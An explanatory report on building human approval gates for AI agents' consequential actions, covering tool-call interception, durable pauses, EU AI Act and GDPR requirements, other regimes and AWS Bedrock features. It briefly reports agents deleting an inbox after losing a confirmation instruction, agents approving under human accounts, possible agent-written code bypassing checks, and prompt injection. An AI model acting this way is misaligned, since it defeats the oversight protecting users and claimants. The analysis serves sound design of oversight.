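# Human approval gates for AI actions: what cloud platforms provide and what building them in-house involves

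## What a human approval gate is and where it sits

A human approval gate is a control that holds an AI system's proposed action until an authorised person approves, changes or refuses it. Organisations use these gates for consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to reverse or that materially affect a person's money, rights, health or access to services. The need has grown with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps and acts through software tools. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent may make a mistaken payment before anyone can review it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services for building agents, and anyone building or judging a gate on those services needs to know which parts the service provides.

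In a hypothetical example, a public benefits agency in an EU country uses an AI agent to work through claims. The agent reads each file and proposes what to do next, 2,000 times a day. The figures are illustrative.

| Proposal | Number per day | If the proposal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the claimant for a document | 1,400 | The claimant loses time |
| Pay a benefit | 500 | Money goes to the wrong person or in the wrong amount |
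| Refuse a claim | 100 | Someone with a right to support goes without it |

### From proposal to action

Developers give a language model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When a task calls for a tool, the model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `refuse_claim` with a claim number and a reason. Nothing happens to the claim until other software reads the request and runs the function. That software then sends the result back to the model, which produces another tool call or a final answer.

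Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI tells developers that they must execute the call themselves, and gives refunds for lost orders as an example of what a tool might do. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* also makes execution the application's responsibility. A gate can therefore sit between the model's request and its execution. When the agency's software receives a `refuse_claim` request, it can show the request to a caseworker instead of running it.

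A customer's application cannot always stop a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and they have usually finished by the time the application receives the response. *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a server-side mode on Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service. The customer registers a function or a gateway, and Bedrock invokes it on the model's behalf. A gate for such a call has to sit inside the registered function or gateway, because one in the customer's application would come too late. Choosing where to put a gate therefore requires knowing who runs each tool.

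### Six steps in the life of a gate

The software intercepts a proposed action, stores it and notifies a reviewer. After the reviewer decides, the software resumes or cancels the action and records what happened.

Suppose the agent proposes to refuse a claim because the claimant's income is too high. Software has to intercept the proposed refusal and compare it with the agency's written rules. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, calls the service that applies the rules a policy decision point, and the software that acts on its answer an enforcement point. The answer is allow, deny or require approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same three answers but calls the third "review", and applies it to actions that are lawful but consequential. The agent may propose the refusal, but a person still has to look at it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026),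 in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe agents that pause before every potentially consequential action, agents that pause only when a risk signal appears, and agents whose work people review after it has run. Review afterwards is not a gate, because a caseworker who reads refusal letters the day after they went out can check their quality but can't stop them.

Next, the software stores the call, because the reviewer may not answer right away and servers may restart in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that writes the tool's name, its parameters, the records it refers to and a risk assessment to a persistent snapshot. After approval, execution resumes from that snapshot, so the action runs with the stored parameters. If the model wrote the call again after approval, it might change the claim number or the reason. A wait that survives restarts and can last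 hours or days is called a durable pause.

Notification sends the request to a reviewer, a person with the competence and authority to decide on it. In the same design, each tool's permission policy determines the reviewer. Meanwhile, the agent gets a reply that the call is pending, with an identifier and an estimated wait, and can carry on with other work. This matters at 2,000 proposals a day, because one refusal that waits over a weekend should not hold up every claim behind it.

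The software has to verify that a person made the decision. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a runtime that gets its yes or no from a "broker", which the operator picks at deployment. The runtime receives only the broker's answer, which a script could supply as easily as a caseworker. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a fintech startup, found agents submitting approvals under human accounts. Of 71 code changes that carried such approvals, 43 had reached production by the study's cutoff. A person may have decided on some of those approvals, but the account name alone could not prove it. The study recommends giving agents their own identities and reserving approval credentials for people.

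After the reviewer decides, the software runs the stored call or drops it. A gate can fail at this step even when its approval screen works correctly. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replayed public workflows from n8n, a workflow automation tool, once with Approve and once with Reject. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after Reject. Three of them never checked the reviewer's answer. One sent a customer reply, one queued a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then wrote the status "Approved". All four passed a check that looked only for whether the source contained a gate.

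Approved actions can also fail to run. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, Deng and colleagues found that 336 of 672 approved actions did not run because the scheduler no longer treated them as pending after the pause. After the scheduling code was repaired, all 672 ran to completion. The fault is real, but half is not a rate to expect in everyday use, because the failures arose in flows with parallel branches or a router, and the runs repeated 42 source proposals many times. At the agency, a Reject that does nothing would cut off a claimant whom the caseworker meant to protect, and a lost approval would leave someone waiting for money recorded as granted.

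The last part of the gate is the record. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* links the request, the decision and the execution through one shared identifier, with a different entry for an approved call that then failed. Recording decision and execution separately is useful because a recorded decision may never reach the software that acts on it. Shaw injected faults such as crashes and network failures into a decision service over 155,946 requests. The service had recorded 287 decisions that never reached the software waiting for them, and another 4,548 arrived after that software's two-second deadline. An auditor who finds "approved" in the agency's records therefore cannot conclude that the claimant was paid.

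### What other controls would miss

Most organisations already have controls that somewhat resemble gates. The weakest is an instruction in the prompt, the text that steers the model's behaviour. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, on an email inbox, with an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that such instructions make a bad action less likely, but nothing blocks the action if the agent attempts it anyway.

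A content filter checks a model's inputs or outputs for problems such as personal data or abusive language. It would pass a courteous refusal letter that contains no one else's data but gets the claimant's income wrong. *Faramesh* (2026) notes that once an output has passed the filter, execution simply proceeds.

Access permissions are a stronger control because they can prevent an agent from making payments at all. But the agency's agent needs to make payments 500 times a day, and the permission that allows them also allows a payment to the wrong account. Kaptein and colleagues observe that access control usually checks who is acting and the type of action, but ignores the action's arguments and what happened before it.

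Logs can reveal a mistake, such as sending the wrong refusal, but only after it has happened. They may still be all an organisation can get from a third-party agent service, since some of these services expose logs but offer no way to intercept a call.

A stop button, or kill switch, halts an agent or a tool at once, but only if someone notices the problem and can reach the button. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue could not stop the deletions from a phone and had to run to the computer. The button also stops all of the agent's work, so if the agency used it over a single wrong refusal, it would hold up the 1,400 document requests as well.

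A gate doesn't catch every problem. An agent may have read a file it shouldn't have before proposing a sound payment, and the reviewer's approval does nothing about that. Kaptein and colleagues add that a large fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that an attacker may lead an agent to the gate through steps that each look harmless. They conclude that human approval is one action available to a wider control system, not a control system in itself. That seems right, so the agency should keep its filters, permissions, logs and stop button when it adds a gate.

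### Confirmation by the user and review by someone else

Plenty of agent software already prompts users to confirm actions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Under its specification, a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in standards language is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. The protocol doesn't prescribe how to ask for approval. The prompts it recommends are a form of end-user confirmation, which is a yes/no question to the person already using the agent.

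That may be enough for someone tidying their own inbox, who knows what they meant and bears the loss if the agent gets it wrong. At the agency, someone other than the user may bear the loss. If a caseworker uses the agent to clear a backlog, the claimant whom a refusal would hurt takes no part in the conversation, and the caseworker has a reason to click yes and move on. If claimants used the agent themselves through a chat window, confirmation would not protect payments at all, because each claimant would be approving their own benefit.

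Accountants addressed this problem long before AI through separation of duties, which means that the person who requests a payment does not approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the principle from financial workflows to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls. It also cites an industry warning that the principle works because people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can by routing them through one another. A second agent is therefore a poor substitute for a second person. Regardless of what the law may require, the agency needs someone other than the claimant or the caseworker running the agent to review refusals.

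### Four layers where a gate might live

Cloud providers sell the components of AI agents in layers. The lowest is the model interface, through which an application sends text and tool descriptions and gets back text or a proposed tool call. On its own, this interface doesn't identify a person with authority over refusals or wait for their decision. OpenAI offers a partial exception, a `require_approval` setting for MCP tools that can pause a program until "you" approve the call. The setting doesn't specify a reviewer, so the agency would still have to find the right caseworker, show them the file and send their answer back.

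The agent framework or runtime sits above the interface. This software runs the loop of model response, tool call and result, and can pause it at a chosen tool. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans agent-generated code for calls to sensitive tools and waits for approval when it finds one. Operators can also set that approval to automatic, so the pause remains in the design but no person reviews the call. Checks at this level often run inside the agent's own process, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses the checks.

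A gateway is a service outside the agent's code that all the agent's tool calls must pass through. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) argues for this kind of separation, in which the model proposes actions and an external environment authorises and executes them. The gate should then hold even if the model follows malicious instructions in a document uploaded by a claimant. Deloitte's *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer*, a consultancy's proposal with no test results, adds short-lived tokens that tie an authorisation to one action and its parameters, so that the gateway can block an altered call. If the agent also holds a password for the payment system, however, it can bypass the gateway and call that system directly. Rule checks are quick, and the client software in Shaw's tests stops waiting for an answer after two seconds. A caseworker needs longer, so another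 part of the system has to hold the request until the caseworker decides.

A workflow engine runs a process as defined steps, stores the progress, and can wait days for an outside event such as a person's answer. Among 5,606 public n8n workflows, Deng and colleagues counted 267 with a built-in wait, 221 of which also contained AI-related steps. The engine controls only the steps defined in it. If the agent calls the payment system from inside one of those steps, the payment goes out while the step is running, and the engine records only that the step began and ended. The agency would probably need both a gateway to intercept the refusal and a workflow engine to hold it until a caseworker has decided.

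## What regulators require of human review

Few laws require a person to approve an AI system's action before it happens. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but mostly leaves the form open. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it for only one kind of biometric identification. Data protection law comes closer to requiring a gate because it restricts decisions made without real human involvement, and it already binds the benefits agency. Voluntary guidance on AI agents from Singapore and from a US financial regulator favours human approval at important steps.

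### Whether the AI Act covers the agency's agent

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. One entry, in the copy at SpringLex (2024), covers systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This entry covers the agency's agent.

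The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that putting a caseworker between the agent and the claimant does not take the system out of the high-risk class, even if the agent then only advises. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, which a caseworker's involvement doesn't change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight can't exempt a system from the class.

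Article 6(3) exempts some systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve work a person has already finished. A provider can use the role people play to help show that a task is that limited. But systems that profile people can't use the exemption, and *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026), a legal commentary on the draft, concludes that each condition has a narrow meaning. An agent that weighs a claimant's income and proposes a refusal does more than prepare for an assessment, and it probably also profiles the claimant.

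The agency also couldn't easily split its agent into separately exempt parts. Under the draft guidelines, components that together materially influence an individual decision count as one system, and the European Commission extends this to agents that work through linked actions. A component can qualify for its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence how the authority examines a case. The 1,400 daily document requests look procedural on their own, but they would fail that test because the same agent uses the replies to decide whether to propose a refusal.

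The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported complaints from business groups that the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk. In September the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still listed the draft as awaiting adoption, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The point about human involvement will probably stay in the final version, because it follows directly from the Act's focus on intended purpose.

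The Act divides its duties between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. If the agency buys a finished benefits system, it would normally be only a deployer. If it builds an agent from a general-purpose model on a cloud service, it probably becomes a provider too. The European Commission notes that an organisation takes on a provider's obligations when it repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. As a provider, the agency would have to design the oversight as well as staff it, and could not assume that Amazon, Microsoft or Google had designed it.

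### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight. Its first paragraph, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It mentions suitable interface tools but not approval. A screen that lets a caseworker watch the agent and step in might be enough if caseworkers could catch mistakes that way, but they probably couldn't with 2,000 proposals a day.

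Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. The agency should arguably plan for a caseworker who approves everything without reading it, because that is easy to foresee.

Under paragraph 3, oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. An agent that sends refusals by itself therefore needs closer oversight than one that drafts letters for a caseworker to sign. The agency also has grounds for overseeing requests for payslips less closely than refusals. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

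Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
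- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The word "reverse" suggests that some systems may act first and let people correct them afterwards. An organisation could therefore argue that it may send refusals automatically and reinstate anyone who turns out to have a valid claim. This argument is weak for benefits, because a claimant who gets the money six weeks late may already have missed a rent payment, and the power to override a refusal is of little use if no caseworker sees the refusal until someone complains. The case against automatic refusals rests on the purpose in paragraph 2 and the proportionality rule in paragraph 3, since nothing in the first four paragraphs expressly requires approval in advance.

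Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires human review before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

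Lawmakers wrote a compulsory gate into Article 14 for only one use, which is good evidence that they didn't intend one for every high-risk system. The general duty may still call for a gate in some cases, because paragraph 5 adds to the measures under paragraph 3 without replacing them.

Article 26 similarly requires investigators to seek authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority when they use biometric identification on recorded material to look for a suspect or a convicted person. They must do so before the search or within 48 hours. The initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence is exempt. This authorisation covers the use of the system in an investigation, whereas Article 14(5) applies to each identification. Because investigators can seek it after the search, it isn't always an approval gate.

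The strongest official support for approval gates comes from a guide to Article 14 of the EU AI Act by Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025). The guide distinguishes between a "human in the loop", who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, and a "human on the loop", who oversees actions afterwards and can reverse them. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when volumes are high. It advises against relying on later correction because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

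One of the guide's worked examples is close to the agency's case. A system proposes an amount of public aid for a family, and a public official checks the proposal against the family's economic and social circumstances before setting the amount. AESIA wants an official involved because the decision has a large effect on the family and the system's proposals don't need to take effect at once. The second reason fits the benefits agency less well, since a family waiting for rent money does need a quick answer. That urgency is a reason to have enough caseworkers, but a poor reason to let the agent refuse people without human review.

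The guide isn't binding. AESIA wrote it in December 2025, before the EU amended the Act, and said it would update the guide afterward. The guide shows how one national authority reads Article 14, and an agency in another country can't assume its own authority will agree.

### The deployer's duty to staff oversight

Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't set qualifications or limit how many cases a person can handle, but it does exclude some reviewers. A temporary worker who knows nothing about benefits law lacks competence. A caseworker who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the agent lacks authority, and one who has a few seconds for each refusal arguably lacks support.

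Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff, but they must follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider can therefore make a gate compulsory in practice by requiring in them that a person approve certain outputs. If the agency built the agent itself, it would write those instructions for its own caseworkers.

Article 26 also imposes duties beyond the approval gate. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, so the agency has to inform claimants even if a caseworker reviews every refusal. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU's database and may not use one that isn't.

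### When the AI Act's duties start

Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU had planned to start enforcing most of these rules on 2 August 2026, but in July it postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

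The human oversight requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page gives both dates, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, cites the new Article 113 as their source. The law firm Arthur Cox compares the old and new deadlines in a table, but gives the original date for products as 2 August 2026, while the European Commission gives it as 2 August 2027.

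An agent in service before the rules start may have longer to comply. The Commission's draft guidelines describe an earlier version of Article 111(2), under which existing systems fall under the high-risk rules only after a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, a date McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* also gives. The Omnibus has since clarified who can use this grace period, so the agency should check the amended article before relying on it. A new model or payment tool might count as a significant change and end the grace period early.

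Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, once the EU has published the standard for that purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, including the one that would cover human oversight, which AESIA identifies as prEN 18229-1. The European Commission also plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Until the oversight standard and the guidelines arrive, companies have no official specification they can use to show that a particular gate satisfies Article 14.

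### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The agency can't wait until 2027, however, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It binds public and private organisations that process personal data in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Granting a benefit has legal effects, just as refusing one does, so Article 22 also concerns the 500 daily payments.

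There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review is not an approval gate, because it happens on request and can come after the decision has taken effect.

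A public agency will usually have to rely on national law for authority to make fully automated decisions. Germany's social code, for instance, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automated means unless the individual case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. An agency under such a law might lawfully automate simple awards. If its country's law has no such authorisation, and neither contract nor consent applies, a refusal made by the agent alone is unlawful. A person must then take part before the agency decides, and an approval gate is the obvious way to ensure that.

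In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data, and merely clicking a button isn't enough. The guidelines aren't law, but they come from the authorities that enforce the GDPR, so an agency that ignored them would need a good explanation.

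The Court of Justice made this stricter in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely someone is to repay a loan. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score and asked it to delete some of her data. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores.

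The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection. The lender couldn't explain how the score was calculated, and Article 22 wouldn't apply to the company that could, because that company had not formally refused the loan.

If the agency's caseworkers approve 99 of every 100 refusals that the agent proposes, usually within seconds, a claimant's lawyer could cite SCHUFA and argue that the agent's proposal was the real decision. The agency could reply that SCHUFA involved two separate companies, whereas the agency is responsible for both the agent and the caseworker, so a claimant is less likely to be left without legal protection. It is uncertain how a court would rule on a single organisation, and it would be unwise to build a gate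 whose legality depends on winning that point. The agency would have a much better defence if its reviewers read the evidence and sometimes disagreed with the agent.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate package on digital rules, to recast it as a list of conditions under which organisations may take fully automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. The EU regulation of July 2026 did not enact this proposal. It amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules, but not the GDPR. The agency should check the proposal's progress before fixing its design, although the change to the contract exception would matter more to lenders than to a public authority.

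### The UK and California

The UK began with the same Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser provisions, in force since February 2026. Organisations subject to UK data protection law may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, provided that they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so decisions about disability benefits would be harder to automate than most.

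Under the UK act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or which documents they must read, but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A British agency could therefore have a person meaningfully review each decision at an approval gate, which keeps it outside the rules on solely automated decisions, or automate the decision and give people a right to human intervention afterwards.

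California's privacy regulator has written a more exact test. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, so they would not apply to a public benefits agency. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. Businesses will have to notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

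These duties apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score of 43 and a reject button would not count as involved. These rules don't require a gate either, because a business can automate the decision and accept the duties. But they give the clearest legal description available of what a reviewer has to do, and an agency in Europe could use it as a design standard.

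California's SB 1120, a law on health insurance denials, comes closest to requiring an approval gate. Since 1 January 2025, it has applied to health plans and disability insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue can make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

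Under SB 1120, an insurer's software may approve a request that clearly meets the criteria, but a clinician must decide before the insurer denies any request. The benefits agency could copy this by sending all 100 refusals to a caseworker and reviewing routine payments less strictly, if national law lets it automate those payments. GDPR Article 22 does not itself distinguish between harmful and favourable outcomes.

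### Guidance written for agents

None of these laws was written with AI agents in mind, but Singapore has published guidance that was. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework sets out good practice for organisations that deploy agents and creates no legal duty.

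The framework advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". Its examples include final decisions in high-risk fields, irreversible actions (such as making payments and sending communications), unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that users set for themselves (such as a maximum purchase price). The list is better read as a set of options from which an organisation has to choose. Read literally, it would cover all 2,000 of the agency's daily proposals, since asking a claimant for a document means sending a message. IMDA is unlikely to intend this, because it also warns in the framework that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

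IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and clear and should show the risk, rather than presenting long logs or raw data. For a simple action, the reviewer may only need to approve or reject, while for a complicated plan, it may help to let them edit it first. High-risk actions can require a written reason. At the agency, a caseworker who has to write one sentence on why a claimant's income is too high will at least need to look at the income.

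The framework recommends auditing the reviewers too. Organisations can track how often people reject or modify the agent's proposals, how long they take, and which reviewers depart sharply from the norm. A low override rate or a very short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is usually right and the cases are easy. Organisations can therefore use these figures to decide where to investigate, but not as proof on their own that the review is sound.

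IMDA advises denying an action by default if the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable or because the agent tries something that no approval policy covers. This is the clearest official statement that a lack of response must never be treated as approval.

IMDA's case studies are less strict about how much one approval should cover. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs its user's approval before editing files, and that approval lasts for the whole session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. The system can require approval again if a later command looks riskier, even when it resembles one the user has already allowed. Standing approvals spare a programmer dozens of prompts, but the agency couldn't sensibly apply them to refusals, because a caseworker who approves one refusal for high income learns nothing about the next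 claimant.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval among the risks. The report suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to restrict what agents can do and how to track their actions, but it creates no new obligations.

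FINRA's rules bind firms whatever technology they use. Rule 3110 requires a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance, but it doesn't prescribe a gate for each action an agent takes. Rule 2210 has long required a qualified principal to approve most communications aimed at retail investors before the firm uses them. If an agent writes such a communication, the firm needs an approval gate, even though the rule isn't specific to AI. Organisations in other fields may have similar duties, which they would miss if they searched only AI law.

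### Where the nine requirements come from

These rules and the way agents work imply nine requirements for an approval gate. The table shows whether each requirement comes from law, voluntary guidance or engineering inference, and applies it to one of the agency's 100 daily refusals. In the table, "law" includes the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, which will apply to new benefits systems from December 2027.

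| Requirement | What it rests on | What it means for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every covered action stops before it takes effect | Law for some decisions (GDPR Article 22, if no exception applies); otherwise guidance | No refusal goes out until a caseworker has decided |
| 2. The pause is durable | Engineering inference | A refusal proposed on Friday evening is still waiting on Monday |
| 3. The request reaches a competent, authorised reviewer | Law (AI Act Article 26(2)) | It goes to a caseworker who knows benefits law and may overrule the agent |
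| 4. The reviewer sees enough to judge | Law (AI Act Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) | The caseworker sees the file, the income evidence, the rule and the agent's reason |
| 5. The reviewer can refuse, change or stop | Law (AI Act Article 14(4)(d) and (e)) | The caseworker can reject the refusal, ask for a document instead or halt the agent |
| 6. Approval covers only the exact action shown | Engineering inference | A change to the claim number or the reason needs a new decision |
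| 7. Silence leads to a safe outcome | Voluntary guidance | The claim stays open and goes to another caseworker |
| 8. The decision is recorded | Partly law (AI Act Article 26(6) on logs) | The record holds the proposal, the decision, the caseworker's identity and the reason |
| 9. The quality of review is checked | Partly law (AI Act Article 14(4)(b) on automation bias) | The agency re-examines a sample of approved refusals |

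The third, fourth and fifth requirements, which describe the reviewer, have the strongest legal basis because several jurisdictions have much the same rules. The EU's data protection authorities and California's regulator both expect a reviewer who understands the case, looks beyond the machine's output and has the power to change the result. If the agency's budget runs short, it should weaken these requirements last.

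The first requirement is to hold every refusal for human review. The agency's legal duty to do so comes from GDPR Article 22, since the AI Act alone is not enough, and it applies only if national law doesn't authorise automated refusals. Holding every refusal also depends on engineering, because a gate can't hold refusals that the agent sends by another route.

None of these laws explicitly requires a durable pause or an exact match between approval and action, but they would achieve little without both. A caseworker can't study a file properly if the approval request disappears when a server restarts. Someone who approved the refusal of claim 1042 took no part in refusing claim 1043, even if the software records otherwise. The agency can justify both requirements as ways to make its legal duties work in practice, but it shouldn't tell a supplier that the AI Act prescribes them.

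Requirement 7 needs particular care with benefits. When IMDA advises denying an action by default, it means the agent's action should not go ahead. If the action is to refuse a claim, denying it leaves the claim open. A developer who misreads "deny by default" could make the software refuse the claim instead, which is the harm the gate exists to prevent. Paying automatically after a deadline would also be wrong, since nobody would have checked whether the claimant was entitled to the money. But the claim can't stay open indefinitely. In some EU countries the law treats an authority's silence after a set period as a refusal, so if nobody answers the approval request, the claim could eventually be refused without anyone having decided to refuse it. The agency therefore needs a deadline for passing the request to another caseworker, well before any legal deadline.

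The AI Act only partly requires records and quality checks of human review. Its logging duty covers what the system generates automatically, which may not include the caseworker's reason for a decision. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a target for override rates or prescribe an audit of individual reviewers. AESIA suggests deliberately giving people wrong proposals to see whether they notice, but only in a test environment, because an error planted in live work could lead to a real one. For example, the agency could build a practice file in which the agent proposes refusing a claim because it misread the claimant's annual income as monthly income, and see which caseworkers approve the refusal.

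## What Amazon Web Services provides

AWS sells the parts of an approval gate separately. Its services can block an agent's tool call, store a waiting request for days and resume the work once a reviewer responds. The customer has to connect these parts and supply the approval screen and the reviewers. AWS no longer accepts new customers for the product with the simplest approval feature.

### Confirmation in Bedrock Agents

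Bedrock Agents, which AWS launched in November 2023, runs an agent from a configuration the customer writes. It has two built-in ways to pause the agent: user confirmation and return of control.

Developers can turn on user confirmation for individual functions in Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, when an agent chooses a function with confirmation turned on, Bedrock sends the function's details and an identifier to the customer's application, which asks the user to confirm or deny and returns the answer. The function runs only if the answer is CONFIRM. AWS recommends the feature as a defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to take an action the user didn't ask for.

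Return of control hands the call over completely to the application, which can check it, let someone edit it, and then run it or drop it. The setting applies to a whole group of functions, so the agency would have to keep `refuse_claim` in a different group from document requests.

AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an employee who asks for three days' leave and gets an editable form. The agent has already checked the request against the employee's balance of five days. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, only the application's own checks can catch it. Similarly, if a caseworker corrects a payment amount on the approval screen, the payment system has to check the new amount.

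AWS states in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its design guidance for agents, that both features rely on the calling application for the approval interface. It considers them better suited to cases where the user is also the approver, and recommends Step Functions callbacks for separate reviewers. The application also has to handle timeouts and escalation. Because an agent's session expires after a set idle time, the application should store the request if the answer may take a while. The agency could build a caseworker's screen on top of return of control, but it would also have to build the queue and the deadline handling.

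New customers can't use either feature. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, since 30 July 2026 only accounts that used the service in the previous 12 months can create agents. Existing agents keep working, and AWS hasn't set a date for ending the service, but it plans no new features.

AWS directs customers to AgentCore, its newer agent platform, and specifically to the AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs the agent's loop. The *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* record a public preview of the harness in April 2026. The harness replaces return of control with inline functions, tools that run in the customer's own code. The *Tools* guide explains that when the agent calls an inline function, the harness pauses, passes the call to the customer's software and continues after it receives a matching result in the same session. A duplicate or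 outdated result can't restart it. The customer still builds the approval screen, chooses the approver and sets the deadline.

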